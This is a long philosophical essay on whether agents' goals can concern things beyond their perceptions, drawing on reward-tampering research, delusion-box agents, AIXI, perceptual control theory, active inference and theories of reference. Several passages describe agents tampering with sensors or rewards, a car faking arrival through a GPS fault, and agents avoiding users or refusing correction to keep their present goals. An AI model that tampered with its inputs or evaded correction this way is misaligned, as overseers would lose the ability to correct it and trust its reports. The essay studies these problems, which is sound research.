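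Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions* (2012), compares several ways of scoring a future in which an agent's utility function changes. One agent scores the future using only its final utility function, while another adds up the utility it will assign at each moment. Heinisch tests them with a bargain, borrowed from Orseau and Ring, that offers an agent the maximum utility from then on if it agrees to become a simpleton that always performs the same action. The first agent always accepts. The second accepts if the later gains outweigh the loss measured by its current utility function, which reminded Heinisch of people who choose their goals for the happiness of achieving them.

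A third agent uses its present utility function throughout, but plans as if its future self will use it too. This can go wrong, as a commenter's example shows. The agent chooses A or B, and later chooses A or B again. Between the two choices, something will change its utility function:

| Sequence of choices | Utility now | Utility after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
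| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

An agent that ignores the change starts with A, expecting to choose A again and get 10. But once its values have changed, it chooses B, and the result is worth −1 by its original values. Another commenter therefore suggested an agent that judges by its present values but predicts that its later self will act on different ones. This agent sees that its second choice will be B whatever it chooses first, so it starts with B and gets 1. People do something like this when they give a friend their car keys before going to a party.

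An agent that judges by its present values can go wrong, because those values can be mistaken. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent in a small grid world that is supposed to collect diamonds but starts out with a reward function that favours rocks. If it passes its user, the user will correct the function. An agent that judges by its present function and foresees what the correction will do avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that ignores future changes does not avoid the user, so it is corrected and collects diamonds. Ignoring future changes, which was a flaw in the commenter's example, is an advantage here.

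None of this helps if the utility function values sensor readings themselves. A robot that values a high reading, and judges only by its present values, will tamper with the sensor and refuse to let anyone correct this behavior. Everitt and colleagues therefore treat tampering with a reward function and tampering with its inputs as separate problems. To illustrate input tampering, they imagine a self-driving car that finds a fault in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving, all with its reward function intact. To avoid the problem, the function has to depend on something other than the GPS reading.

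### Valuing something the agent does not see

Hibbard's 2012 paper describes an agent whose utility depends on a variable that it does not directly observe. The idea came from thinking about his dogs, who were out of sight as he wrote. He was confident that they were in the kitchen, and he believed that they were resting because he could not hear them. Their happiness is one of his motives, and he judged that they were reasonably happy using a mental model he had built from things he had seen and heard. He therefore had a reason to avoid delusions that would distort this model. Watching a film that evening would not distort it, because he would know that the film was make-believe and would not use it to update his beliefs about the kitchen.

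In the first of his two formal examples, the world contains three switches that change at every step according to a rule. The agent sees two of them and guesses the state of the third. At each step it scores 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, but its observations do not include the score.

The agent first has to discover that there is a third switch. The two visible switches go through a seven-step cycle, but they have only four combinations, so they could not produce that cycle by themselves. The agent can also block its own view for a few steps, and when it looks again, the cycle has usually advanced by that many steps. The shortest explanation that fits is a third switch that the agent cannot see. Researchers call this a latent variable, which a model infers from observations but never observes directly.

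Hibbard's version of the delusion box lets the agent set its observations of the two visible switches to anything it likes, but the box does not affect the hidden switch. To score well, the agent must infer the hidden switch's position from the visible ones. At each step there is a 1% chance that one of the visible switches breaks the rule that governs them, which throws off the rest of the cycle. An agent using the box cannot see this happen, so its guesses about the hidden switch get worse the longer it uses the box. Hibbard shows that the agent will choose not to use the box.

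In his second example, the agent has to predict a switch that keeps its position for four steps and then takes a new one at random. An agent that watches the switch can be sure of its next position three times out of four and has an even chance of guessing it the fourth time, which gives an average score of 0.875. If it always uses the box, its average falls to 0.5.

These agents avoid the box because they need information, not because they object to being deceived. If the rule were perfectly reliable, an agent that had learned it would no longer need information, because it could predict the hidden switch forever without looking. Hibbard acknowledges that such an agent would place no higher value on continued observations. It would also have no reason to use the box, since a false view of the visible switches adds nothing to its score. But if it did use the box, it would still guess correctly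 every time and achieve its goal.

Hibbard relied on examples and did not prove that all agents of this kind avoid self-delusion. His agents also only have to guess the positions of switches they cannot affect, whereas a person who cares about dogs wants to feed them. The robot that values stamps has another reason to leave its sensor alone, because tampering would take time it could spend buying stamps. All of this requires the agent to have an accurate model, although Hibbard points out that an agent with a bad model has more urgent problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves.

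Another difficulty in using the example to support external goals is that the agent can soon check its guess about the hidden switch, because one of the visible switches copies it a step later. The parent who will not live to see the children prosper cannot check how things turn out.

### The objection that states reduce to perceptions

A commenter under *The Domain of Your Utility Function* argued that the distinction between valuing observations and valuing states of the world doesn't hold. In the commenter's view, apart from what it inherits, an agent learns about the world only through sense data, counting data from sensors on its own internal state. So it has to reconstruct the state of the world from its perceptions before it can apply a utility function to that state. The commenter concluded that the utility functions over the world that an agent can calculate are a subset of those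 determined by its perceptions.

The mathematics supports much of this. Take any utility function over states, u(s). For each history, the agent's model gives a probability to every state that the world might be in. Define a new function as the average utility of those states:

u(h) = E[u(s) given h] = sum over s of P(s given h) × u(s)

This is a function of the history alone, and it is essentially the one that Hibbard gives his agents. It also ranks every plan exactly as the original did. To see why, average it over the histories that a plan might produce:

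sum over h of P(h given the plan) × u(h) = sum over s of P(s given the plan) × u(s)

The left side takes the expected utility of the world's state given each history, then averages over histories. The right side averages over all the states at once. The two are equal, just as a country's average income is the same whether it is calculated from individual incomes or from town averages weighted by population. So if the agent's model assigns probabilities to states and the sums are finite, then for any utility function over states there is a utility function over histories that gives the same expected utility.

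But a history is more than a sequence of perceptions. Suppose the robot can tamper with its sensor to make it read 10 instead of 1,000. It might then see a reading of 10 after either of two histories:

| History | Observation-based utility | u(h) = E[stamps given h] |
|---|---|---|
| Buy, then a reading of 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tamper, then a reading of 10 | 10 | 0 |

No function of the reading alone can produce the last column, because the reading is the same in both rows. The function over histories can, because the rows contain different actions and the robot's model predicts how those actions affect the inventory. Hibbard makes a similar point about his switches. If u(h) did not depend on the agent's actions, the agent could not take into account that some of them stop it from seeing.

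The commenter could reply that an agent perceives its own actions, or at least remembers them, so they count as perceptions too. But this broad use of the word brings back the problem of memory. The robot that tampers and forgets has a history that includes the tampering, but its future self has no record of it. When the present robot predicts what would follow, it scores the full history, including the tampering it will forget. A utility function over what the future robot can recall would give a different answer. So the reduction to histories is sound, but it is not a reduction to experience.

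### A deathbed bequest

Suppose a dying woman can tell her solicitor to leave her savings either to the village library or to a distant cousin. Either way, the solicitor will say "understood", and she will die a few minutes later without hearing anything more. She thinks the library has a 70% chance of surviving with the money and a 40% chance without it.

The two acts lead to the same observations. If her utility depends only on those observations, it is the same for both acts, and she has no reason to prefer either. Suppose instead that her utility depends on the state of the world, and is 1 for futures in which the library survives and 0 for the rest. The corresponding function over histories assigns 0.7 to the history in which she names the library and 0.4 to the one in which she names her cousin. Both histories end with the same observation, so the difference in value comes entirely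 from the action. Even after the reduction, then, an agent can prefer one act to another because of an outcome that will never affect what it observes.

A real woman would hear herself speak, so her observations would not be quite identical, but the observation-based account still fails. Someone who valued the sound of the word "library" would be content to hear a recording of it while the money went to the cousin. She might also enjoy knowing that she had helped, but a memory wipe would remove that pleasure without changing the 0.7 and 0.4.

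A better objection is that she might value the act of giving for its own sake, which would be a pure case of what Andreoni called warm glow. A function over histories could assign 0.7 to any history in which she names the library, whatever she believed about its prospects. Her choice on this occasion would not reveal whether she has this function, but the two functions assign different values to other histories. Suppose the solicitor had mentioned, before she decided, that the council had already demolished the library. The value of naming it would drop to 0 if she wants the library to survive, because her model would now predict with certainty that it won't, but would stay at 0.7 if she values the gift itself. A utility function over histories can represent a concern about the library only if it depends on the evidence about the library in every history she might have had.

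She will never see what becomes of her bequest, but she can base her estimates of 70% and 40% on other people's bequests. She may know of libraries that closed for lack of money and others that a legacy saved, and her model applies what she learned from them to her own case. An agent in Hibbard's framework generalizes in the same way when it prefers the shortest explanation of its past, because the simplest explanation of why legacies have saved libraries is unlikely to include an exception for legacies whose effects she doesn't observe.

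### Histories that end

Death raises a technical problem for many formal models of agents, because they assume that history goes on forever. The best known is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to simpler ones, and acts to maximise its total reward, though no real computer could run it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces AIXI's reward with a utility function over histories, and allows those histories to be finite as well as infinite.

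In the standard version, an agent whose history ends keeps the rewards it has collected and gets nothing more. Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with a choice between a safe action that gives a reward of 1 at every step and a perilous one that gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. If the first step's reward counts a half and each later one counts half as much as the one before, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the perilous action is worth 2/3. Death is bad for this agent only because it loses the rewards that would have followed. If the dying woman were such an agent, her last words would make no difference to her total reward.

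With a general utility function, a designer can give any value to a history that ends, including a value that depends on its last action. For example, the history that stops after she names the library can be worth 0.7, and the one that stops after she names her cousin can be worth 0.4. Wyeth and Hutter prove that such an agent always has a best policy if its utility function is continuous. Continuity means, roughly, that once a history is long enough, later events can change its value only slightly.

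They also show that otherwise there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can claim a prize once, and the prize is worth 1 − 1/t if the agent claims it at step t. Waiting one more step always gives a slightly bigger prize, but waiting forever gives none, so no policy is best. People may have wishes with this structure. For example, someone who wants to be as well prepared as possible before starting a family can always wait another year. The theorem does not cover such wishes, but it covers many others, and they need not concern the agent's rewards or perceptions.

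Wyeth and Hutter doubt that their formalism should treat the end of a history as death. They argue that when one of AIXI's hypotheses stops making predictions, it is just as natural to read this as total ignorance of what comes next. One way to handle that ignorance is to assume the worst continuation that is still possible. A woman who reasoned like this would assume that the library would close whatever she did, and would have no reason to prefer one bequest to the other. So whether she can rank the two bequests depends on how her model treats the time after her observations stop, as well as on what her utility function is about.

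### How much the reduction helps

Proving that a suitable function over histories exists is much easier than finding it. Everitt and colleagues show that if some fixed policy reliably performs a task, then there is a reward function over histories that avoids tampering with inputs, because it gives reward only as long as the agent has followed that policy. In one of their grid worlds, an agent earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area, and can cheat by adding fake diamonds to its own view. A reward function that gives reward only if the agent takes one step up, moves to the right and stops would prevent this. But anyone who could write such a function would already know how to do the task, and could program the moves directly. A designer wants a function that rewards success by whatever route the agent reaches it.

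Everitt and colleagues take from Hibbard the alternative of basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the state. In their analysis, the agent uses its present predictive model to work out what it would be right to believe after each sequence of actions and observations, and applies the reward function to that. The robot that valued its later belief was willing to tamper and forget, but a robot built this way would work out that there were no stamps after the wipe, whatever its future self might think.

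Their approach is limited because the reward function must be able to read the agent's beliefs. One model might record 90% confidence that the world is in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another might record it as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched from one model to the other, the same reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may try to prevent any change to its model, including improvements. Everitt and colleagues can remove this incentive by having the agent plan as if its present model will choose all its future actions. What should happen to a goal when the model behind it does change is a separate and large question.

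A belief also cannot contain more information than the history it summarises. If nothing the agent has done or seen bears on whether the library will survive, it cannot work out the answer by reflection. Everitt and colleagues add that, for a model trained only to predict observations, representing something is useful only if some possible observation could reveal it. The dying woman avoids this problem because people can observe libraries, even if she will not observe this one in ten years' time. An agent does face the problem if it cares about, say, the happiness of creatures in a region of space from which no signal can reach it. Its model might include them because the simplest account of the universe does, but no observation could correct the model if it were wrong about them.

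### What is left of the distinction

The reduction also works in the other direction, because any utility function over observations is also a utility function over states of the world. An agent's sensors, memory and past actions are all parts of the world, so a complete description of the state, including the past, would include the agent's history. The robot that wants its sensor to read 1,000 wants the world to be in one of the states in which the sensor reads 1,000. If every goal counted as internal because it can be written as a function of histories, every goal would also count as external by the same reasoning, and the labels would not distinguish between goals.

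An internal goal gives the same value to any two futures that the agent would experience in the same way, while an external goal can value them differently because of how they affect something outside the agent's experience. The robot shows an external goal by refusing to tamper even when it would forget doing so, and the dying woman shows one because her preference would disappear if she learned that the library was gone. A person or a machine could pass these tests with only its own history as evidence.

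The reduction also leaves out whether the goal is fulfilled. Suppose two worlds agree on everything the woman ever did or saw, but the library survives in one and closes in the other. Her history has the same value, 0.7, in both, while the utility of the state is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The function over histories is enough to explain her choices, but only the function over states records whether she got what she wanted. This difference cannot affect her behaviour, since by then she has no more choices to make, so someone who thinks goals are only summaries of behaviour may dismiss it. But the 0.7 was an estimate of the library's chances, and she could fairly say that she cared about the number only as a guide to what would happen to the library.

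## Theories on which every goal concerns perceptions or reward

Three scientific theories seem to leave no room for the dying woman's concern about the library. In perceptual control theory, behaviour keeps a person's perceptions close to the values they want. In active inference, people act to bring about the sensations they expect. In the reward hypothesis, from computer science, every goal amounts to maximising a number that the agent receives. Each theory could be right about how people pursue what they care about without settling what they care about. One way to check is to work out what each theory predicts a person would do if offered a false perception of success.

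### A control loop in the shower

William Powers set out perceptual control theory in a 1973 book, *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, and *Living Control Systems*, a recent article about honeybees, still describes behaviour in his terms. Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, illustrate the theory with someone taking a shower. The person feels how warm the water is and compares this with how warm they want it, which is the reference value. Any difference between the two makes them turn the tap. This changes the water, which changes what they feel, and so on around the loop. In a simple version:

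perceived temperature = heat added by the tap + temperature of the unheated water

heat added by the tap = gain × (reference − perceived temperature)

The gain is how strongly the person reacts to each degree of error. Combining the two lines gives:

perceived temperature = (gain × reference + temperature of the unheated water) / (gain + 1)

*Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) reports that people in tracking experiments typically behaved as if their gain was at least 30. With a gain of 30, a reference of 38°C and unheated water at 15°C, the shower settles at 37.26°C. If the unheated water then drops to 5°C, the shower falls only to 36.94°C, because the person turns the tap to add 9.68 degrees more heat.

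Powers applied the same reasoning to animals that press a lever for food. Suppose an animal keeps its supply at two pellets a minute and must press ten times for each pellet. It will press 20 times a minute. If an experimenter adds one free pellet a minute, it will press ten times, and if the experimenter adds two, it will stop. The animal is controlling its food supply, and pressing is only its means of doing so.

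Powers drew a conclusion from such cases that sounds very much like the internal view. He wrote that a natural control system can be organised only around effects on its inputs, because they "contain all consequences of its actions that can conceivably matter" to it. *Allostatic Self-efficacy*, an article on fatigue and depression, gives a milder version. On this version, a living system's goal is to control quantities in its environment that it needs for survival, and controlling the sensory inputs that reflect them is its only means of doing so.

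### Finding the controlled variable

Supporters of the theory have a test for what someone is controlling. The researcher guesses a variable, works out how far a disturbance would move it if nobody resisted, and applies the disturbance. If the variable moves much less than that, and the person's actions account for the difference, the guess may be right. The researcher also checks that control fails when the person can no longer perceive the variable.

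Willett and colleagues showed that people can watch someone act and still miss the person's goal. They filmed two people drawing on a whiteboard, each with a pen in one loop of a knotted rubber band. One of them, a volunteer, had instructions to keep the knot over a dot. None of the roughly 100 people who watched the video in the first study worked this out, and in an online study only 26 of 203 people new to the demonstration did. Many thought the volunteer was drawing something, such as two kangaroos boxing. Yet a computer model designed only to control the knot's position produced pen movements that correlated 0.98 with the volunteer's.

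The model's typical error was 7% of the range of movement when the target position for the knot was exactly over the dot, but 3% when the target was to one side. The volunteer had been looking at the board from an angle, so the knot seemed to be over the dot when it was slightly off. Willett and colleagues concluded that the volunteer was controlling the perceived distance between the knot and the dot, not the actual distance.

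This is good evidence about what guided the pen, but weaker evidence about what the volunteer wanted, since someone who wanted the knot over the dot would have made the same mistake. A better test would be to tell the volunteer about the viewing angle and see whether they moved the knot.

Powers himself described a similar case. A helmsman who remembers that magnetic north lies west of true north may hold the compass reading several degrees east of the intended course. Powers used this to show that people can choose their own reference values. But the helmsman also seems to choose this value for the sake of the ship's actual direction, since it would be easy to make the reading match the intended course.

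A defender of the theory can reply that the helmsman perceives the ship's direction too, by combining the compass reading with memory. The theory allows for this because its control loops form a hierarchy, where higher loops set the reference values of lower ones. The reply is reasonable, but it makes "perception" include whatever a person concludes from their world model. If the dying woman's estimate of the library's chances counts as a perception, then controlling perceptions is compatible with caring about the library.

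### Lights on a sealed box

Powers thought that something exists beyond our perceptions. In an email discussion published in *Threads from CSGNet* (Andrews, Cziko and colleagues, 1992), he compared the world to a sealed box with buttons and lights on its surface. The lights are a person's perceptions and the buttons are their actions. Players earn $5 for each minute they keep certain lights in the right state. Trial and error earns them little, so they imagine circuits inside the box, and eventually their model predicts the lights extremely well. Lights also change when nobody presses a button, which Powers took as evidence that something in the box acts independently of the players.

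Another participant, Wayne Hershberger, objected that if nobody can open the box, nobody can check whether a model matches its contents, so the claim that one does is empty. Powers agreed that nobody could be certain, but still thought a real world was the most reasonable hypothesis.

Their dispute was about knowledge. Powers simply stipulated that the players valued the lights. He also mentioned in passing that there might be little men in the box. A player who believed this could press a button to feed them, even if doing so would never change a light.

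### When the sensor is wrong

A simple control loop cannot correct for a false perception. If the bather's skin made the water feel 10 degrees warmer than it was, the loop in the example would settle at a perceived temperature of 37.58°C, with the water at 27.58°C. But the loop does not choose this outcome, because it does not compare possible futures. Someone deciding between Pill A, which saves their friend, and Pill B, which makes them believe that the friend is well, has to imagine what each pill would do.

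Perceptual control theory includes an imagination mode for this kind of simulation. A supporter could say that people refuse Pill B because imagining it creates a large error now, perhaps between how they think the friend will fare and how they want the friend to fare. A person who controls only how cheerful they will feel would take it. So we can't use the theory to predict a person's choice about the pills until we know which variables they control.

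The test can't easily settle this for a bequest, because it requires an observer to watch a person correct disturbances, and the dying woman will be unable to correct anything that happens to the library. Powers's claim about inputs is most convincing for behaviour that people adjust as they go, such as steering or washing, whereas her decision is a single act based on a prediction.

### Expected free energy

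Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed, describes both perception and action in terms of probabilities. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) gives the example of an agent near a source of heat. The feeling of warmth is an observation, and the temperature of the source is a hidden state, which the agent has to infer. The agent forms beliefs about hidden states by minimising a quantity called variational free energy, which keeps its beliefs consistent with what it senses. It chooses actions by minimising a different quantity, expected free energy:

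G(plan) = D[Q(o given the plan) ‖ P(o)] + average over s of H[P(o given s)]

The first term is called risk. Q(o given the plan) is the set of probabilities that the agent assigns to its future observations if it follows the plan, and P(o) describes the observations it prefers. D measures how far apart they are:

D[Q ‖ P] = sum over o of Q(o) × ln(Q(o) / P(o))

It is zero when the agent predicts exactly what it prefers. The preferences are written as probabilities, so an agent that likes warmth has a P(o) that gives warmth a very high probability.

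The second term is called ambiguity. H is entropy, which here measures how uncertain the agent would be about its observation even if it knew the hidden state. The term averages this entropy over the hidden states, weighting each state by its probability under the plan. Ambiguity gives agents a reason to prefer situations in which their senses are informative, such as a lit room when they are looking for their keys.

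Written this way, the formula puts the agent's preferences on observations. But *Active Inference and Human--Computer Interaction* (2024) points out that it is sometimes convenient to put them on hidden states. The risk then becomes:

D[Q(s given the plan) ‖ P(s)]

Suppose a father can heat his baby's cold bedroom, which has a 90% chance of working, or hold the thermometer in his hand, which makes it read warm for certain but leaves the room cold. If he leaves it alone, the thermometer is accurate. He has a preference of 99% for warmth, which could concern either the reading or the room. There is no ambiguity, since the reading is certain once it is settled how warm the room is and whether he is holding the thermometer. The risk is therefore the whole of G:

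| What the preference is about | Heat the room | Hold the thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| The reading | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| The room | 0.14 | 4.61 |

The theory covers both a father whose preference is about the thermometer reading and one whose preference is about the room's temperature. Each chooses the action with the lower number, so the first holds the thermometer and the second heats the room.

Some proponents clearly describe goals that concern hidden states. A 2026 review, *“Being You. A New Science of Consciousness” by Anil Seth*, quotes Seth on how the body controls its temperature, which the brain has to infer. Seth writes that the goal is "to *regulate* this inferred hidden cause". A person's temperature is inside their body but outside their mind and sensory inputs, so regulating it is an external goal by the definitions used here.

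Defining preferences over observations has practical advantages. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) notes that a designer then needs only snapshots of the desired situation, and that an agent can infer preferred states from preferred observations. The inference can go wrong because different states can produce the same observation. A snapshot of a thermometer with a warm reading is equally consistent with a warm room and a warm hand on the thermometer.

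### The dark room

A well-known objection to Friston's approach is that if living things act to avoid surprise, they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing surprising would happen to them. Yet people leave dark rooms all the time, often to look for something new.

Friston replies that surprise depends on what kind of creature is in the room. *Scaling active inference* (2019) defines the surprise of an observation as −ln P(o), where P is its probability under the agent's model, which includes the agent's preferences. If someone's model gives a probability of 0.01 to a day without food, the surprise of such a day is 4.6, compared with 0.01 for a day with food. A person locked in an empty room may be sure that they will go hungry, but the hunger is still surprising in this technical sense because it is improbable for the sort of creature they are. *Scaling active inference*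 also separates out a plan's intrinsic value, which is the amount the agent expects to learn from it, and an agent in a dark room soon has nothing left to learn.

The reply answers the objection but makes the theory harder to test. If a man did stay in the dark room, a theorist could say that he must have expected darkness, much as the philosophers in Soares's story found that the robot always chose the option with more stampyness. To avoid this, researchers have to estimate a person's preferences from one set of choices and use those preferences to predict a different set.

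The reply also doesn't rule out a better room, such as Nozick's experience machine, which could simulate all the meals, friends and achievements that a person's model leads them to expect. If their preferences are about observations, the machine suits them very well, except for anything they still want to learn about the real world. They should refuse it if their preferences are about hidden states, such as whether their friends are real. Most people in the surveys refused Nozick's original offer, and active inference can accommodate them as easily as those who accepted.

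### Five conditions for reward

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number, called reward, that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out what must be true of a goal for this to hold. It represents a goal as a ranking of histories and of gambles between them.

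Four of their conditions are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. One is transitivity, which de Blanc also relied on in defending external goals. Completeness requires the agent to rank any two options or count them as equally good. In Bowling and colleagues' examples, independence requires someone who prefers an apple to a banana to also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate. Continuity requires someone who ranks the apple first, the banana second and the chocolate last to find some gamble between the apple and the chocolate exactly as good as the banana.

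With these four conditions, there is a utility function over histories, and the reward for each step can simply be the amount by which that step changes the utility. But the agent may need to remember its entire past to work this out. A fifth condition, called temporal γ-indifference, allows the reward to depend only on the latest step:

u(a step followed by history h) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(h)

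Here r is the reward, and γ, a number from 0 to 1, is the weight on the rest of the history after that step. A first step can make later differences matter less, but it can't reverse them.

Some ordinary goals break this rule. Suppose a mother wants her children, Anna and Ben, to take turns going on outings with her. After an outing with Anna she prefers one with Ben, and after one with Ben she prefers one with Anna. The first preference requires u(Ben) to be higher than u(Anna), and the second requires the opposite. The problem disappears if her observations include a note of whose turn it is, because the reward can then depend on the note.

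Other goals are harder to express as reward. Bowling and colleagues mention that someone might be unable to compare justice with mercy, which would violate the completeness axiom. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a reward function cannot represent incomparable goals and that researchers should be open to other ways of describing what agents want. People's choices also violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so a person can have a coherent goal and pursue it badly.

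Whether a goal is internal is a separate question from these difficulties. It arises earlier, when Bowling and colleagues assume that goals are rankings of histories. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that an agent in this framework receives only a stream of observations, so its wants "must manifest in terms of steering the agent's observable experience". This overstates what the mathematics requires, because histories also contain actions. The dying woman's two possible bequests, for example, differ only in what she does.

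Bowling and colleagues also consider goals that belong to an agent's designer rather than to the agent. The designer ranks histories of their own observations and sends the agent a reward. Since the designer may see things the agent cannot, the agent can work towards results it will never observe. But the goal still concerns someone's observations, so it would not satisfy a parent who cares about what happens after everyone who might report it has died.

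### Reward as a signal and as notation

*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes Sutton and three colleagues, who call reward "a special scalar observation". If reward is an observation, an agent that tries to maximize it has the same reason to use a delusion box as Ring and Orseau's reward seeker.

Abel and Ho instead treat reward as a notation for preferences between ways of behaving, so a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. Two reward functions express the same goal if they rank those ways of behaving in the same order. Saying that the woman maximises reward then means only that she ranks naming the library above naming her cousin. The offer of a false report of the library's success would not tempt her unless she ranked accepting it even higher.

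A proponent could answer that reward in people is more than notation, because brains produce reward signals. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) observes that researchers use "goal" both for maximising reward and for accomplishments such as grasping a spoon. It suggests that, if the hypothesis holds for people, evolution shaped their reward signals to steer them towards such accomplishments. A child may well learn to use a spoon because success produces a signal in the brain, but the child may still want the food rather than the signal.

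Some people seem to pursue the signal, as when they take a drug purely for how it feels. Others, like Hibbard, refuse drugs because they care about other things. Both groups' preferences could satisfy all five of Bowling's conditions.

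## How a goal can refer to something beyond the senses

The stamp-collecting robot keeps a number in its memory as an estimate of how many stamps it owns. Its programmer may have labelled the number "stamps", but the program would run the same way if the label were "bottle caps". The robot's past doesn't settle what the number refers to either. If the robot has never come across a forgery, the number has matched the count of stamp-shaped pieces of paper in its inventory just as well as the count of stamps. Similarly, when a mother thinks about her son, something has to make the pattern of activity in her brain about him and not about how he looks.

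The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* traces the problem to the philosopher Franz Brentano (1838–1917), who thought nobody could desire chocolate unless chocolate was in some way presented to their mind. The difficulty is explaining what in a brain or a machine could present it.

### Pictures, words and causes

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that resembling something is not enough to make a mental state about that thing. If he is right, a mental picture that looks like a stamp need not be about stamps. One of his examples, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument*, is an ant that happens to trace a picture of Winston Churchill in the sand. Few people would say that the ant had represented Churchill, since it has never seen or heard of him. The same applies to pictures in the mind.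 Putnam imagined people on a planet without trees who find a sheet of paper on which spilled paint has happened to form the shape of a tree. They may then have exactly the mental picture that someone on Earth has when thinking of a tree, but they are not thinking of trees.

Putnam held that a word or picture refers to a thing only if the two have an appropriate causal connection. The robot's number has such a connection with stamps, because buying a stamp makes the number go up.

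In 1975 Putnam argued that two people can be alike inside and still mean different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* describes his example of Oscar, who lives on Earth and does not know that water is H2O, and his double Toscar, who lives on a planet exactly like Earth except that water is replaced by a different liquid that looks and behaves the same in ordinary conditions. When they say "water", Oscar refers to H2O and Toscar refers to the other liquid, although neither could tell the liquids apart. Tyler Burge extended the argument from words to thoughts in 1979. The resulting view, called content externalism, is that what people think depends partly on their surroundings.

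The same reasoning applies to desires. Suppose Oscar asks for a glass of water and someone secretly hands him the other liquid. It quenches his thirst and he never finds out, but he did not get the water he wanted. Or suppose two mothers, one on each planet, have identical brains, and each wants her own son to prosper. If the son on Earth does well after both mothers have died, and his double goes bankrupt, only the mother on Earth got what she wanted.

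Some philosophers would insist that Oscar and Toscar also want the same thing in one sense, perhaps the clear, drinkable liquid that fills the local lakes. That seems fair, but this liquid is still something outside their heads. So someone can reject content externalism and still accept that people want things beyond their own minds.

Causal connections can also run through other people. Putnam and Saul Kripke pointed out that people can refer to things they know little about by using words they got from others. A villager who cannot tell an elm from a beech, and has the same mental picture of both, can still want the village elms to survive a disease. The villager's word "elm" refers to elms because it came from people who can recognise them, and because the villager would accept an expert's correction. Similarly, someone who has only read a political prisoner's name in a newspaper can want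 that particular prisoner to go free, because the name has passed from speaker to speaker, starting with somebody who knew the prisoner.

Goals about the future are harder for a causal theory to explain. The student who wants every generation to have devoted readers of *Ulysses* has a goal about people who do not yet exist, and nothing in the next century can have caused the student's present thoughts. The best reply is that the parts of a thought need a causal connection to what they refer to, but not every combination of those parts does. Abel and Ho emphasise that goals combine in this way. Someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury can form the goal of running it uninjured, and will still train but lengthen the practice runs gradually. Similarly, the student has experience of readers, books and the passing of time, and can combine these ideas into a goal about future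 readers.

### A brain in a vat that loves a dog

Putnam's best-known case is a brain that has always floated in a vat, while a computer stimulates its nerve endings just as a body would. Suppose this brain has had years of experiences of living with a dog called Rex. It has never encountered a dog or anyone who has, so by Putnam's causal condition its word "dog" does not refer to dogs. Its word "vat" does not refer to vats either, so Putnam concluded that such a brain could not truthfully say it was a brain in a vat.

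The brain seems to care about something when it worries about Rex. Putnam suggested several things its words might refer to, including features of the computer program that produces its experiences. Whether this gives the brain an external goal depends on how the program works. One program might keep a continuous record of Rex's age, hunger and sleeping place, and update it even while the brain is thinking about something else. The brain's worry would then be about that record, which is outside its mind and inputs. If an engineer deleted the record and had the computer send the brain a convincing substitute, the brain would be as badly deceived as Soares's reader whose dog the psychologist has shot. Another program might produce doglike sights and sounds only when the brain looks, so the worry would have nothing to be about the rest of the time.

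The brain might object that it wanted an animal that enjoys its walks, not a record in good order, and that a record does not enjoy anything. This objection has force because the brain knows enjoyment from its own experience and did not have to learn about it from dogs, so its word "enjoy" may well mean what everyone else's does. Its wish for Rex then has two parts. One refers to whatever has been causing its experiences of him, and the other requires that this thing have feelings. If the record has none, the brain is mistaken about Rex in a way that matters to it.

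However, somebody whose brain went into the vat yesterday can still think about her real dog, even while the computer shows her a fake, because her thoughts about it come from years of living with it. Likewise, a customer who enters Nozick's experience machine for two years can still wish their real family well. The causal theory does not specify when decades of simulated dogs would change what her word "dog" refers to, and there may be no exact date.

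The theory also suggests another way to read De Brigard's survey, in which people imagined learning that they had spent their whole lives in a machine. Many chose to stay. If their thoughts about their friends and family had always referred to characters in the program, leaving would mean abandoning everyone they cared about. Some of those people may therefore have chosen to stay out of loyalty to these characters, which is an external goal, rather than a preference for familiar experiences.

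A common objection to Putnam is that, if he is right, people cannot know what their own words mean, since they cannot tell from their experiences alone what has caused those experiences. Ludwig (1992) argues in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference* that a causal theory does not have this consequence, although he criticises Putnam's argument for it. For goals, the objection is less serious than it sounds, because the brain can know that it wants Rex to be well without knowing what Rex is, much as people in 1750 knew that they wanted water without knowing its chemistry.

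### The frog and the fly

Causal theories also face a difficulty in ordinary perception. When a person sees a stamp, the stamp causes activity in their brain, but so do the light from the stamp, the image on the retina and the signals in the optic nerve. A causal theory must explain why the person's mental state is about the stamp, which is the distal cause, rather than the proximal signal at the senses. Philosophers call this the distality problem.

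Their usual example is a frog that snaps at flies:

fly → light → dark spot on the retina → nerve signals → state of the frog's brain → snap

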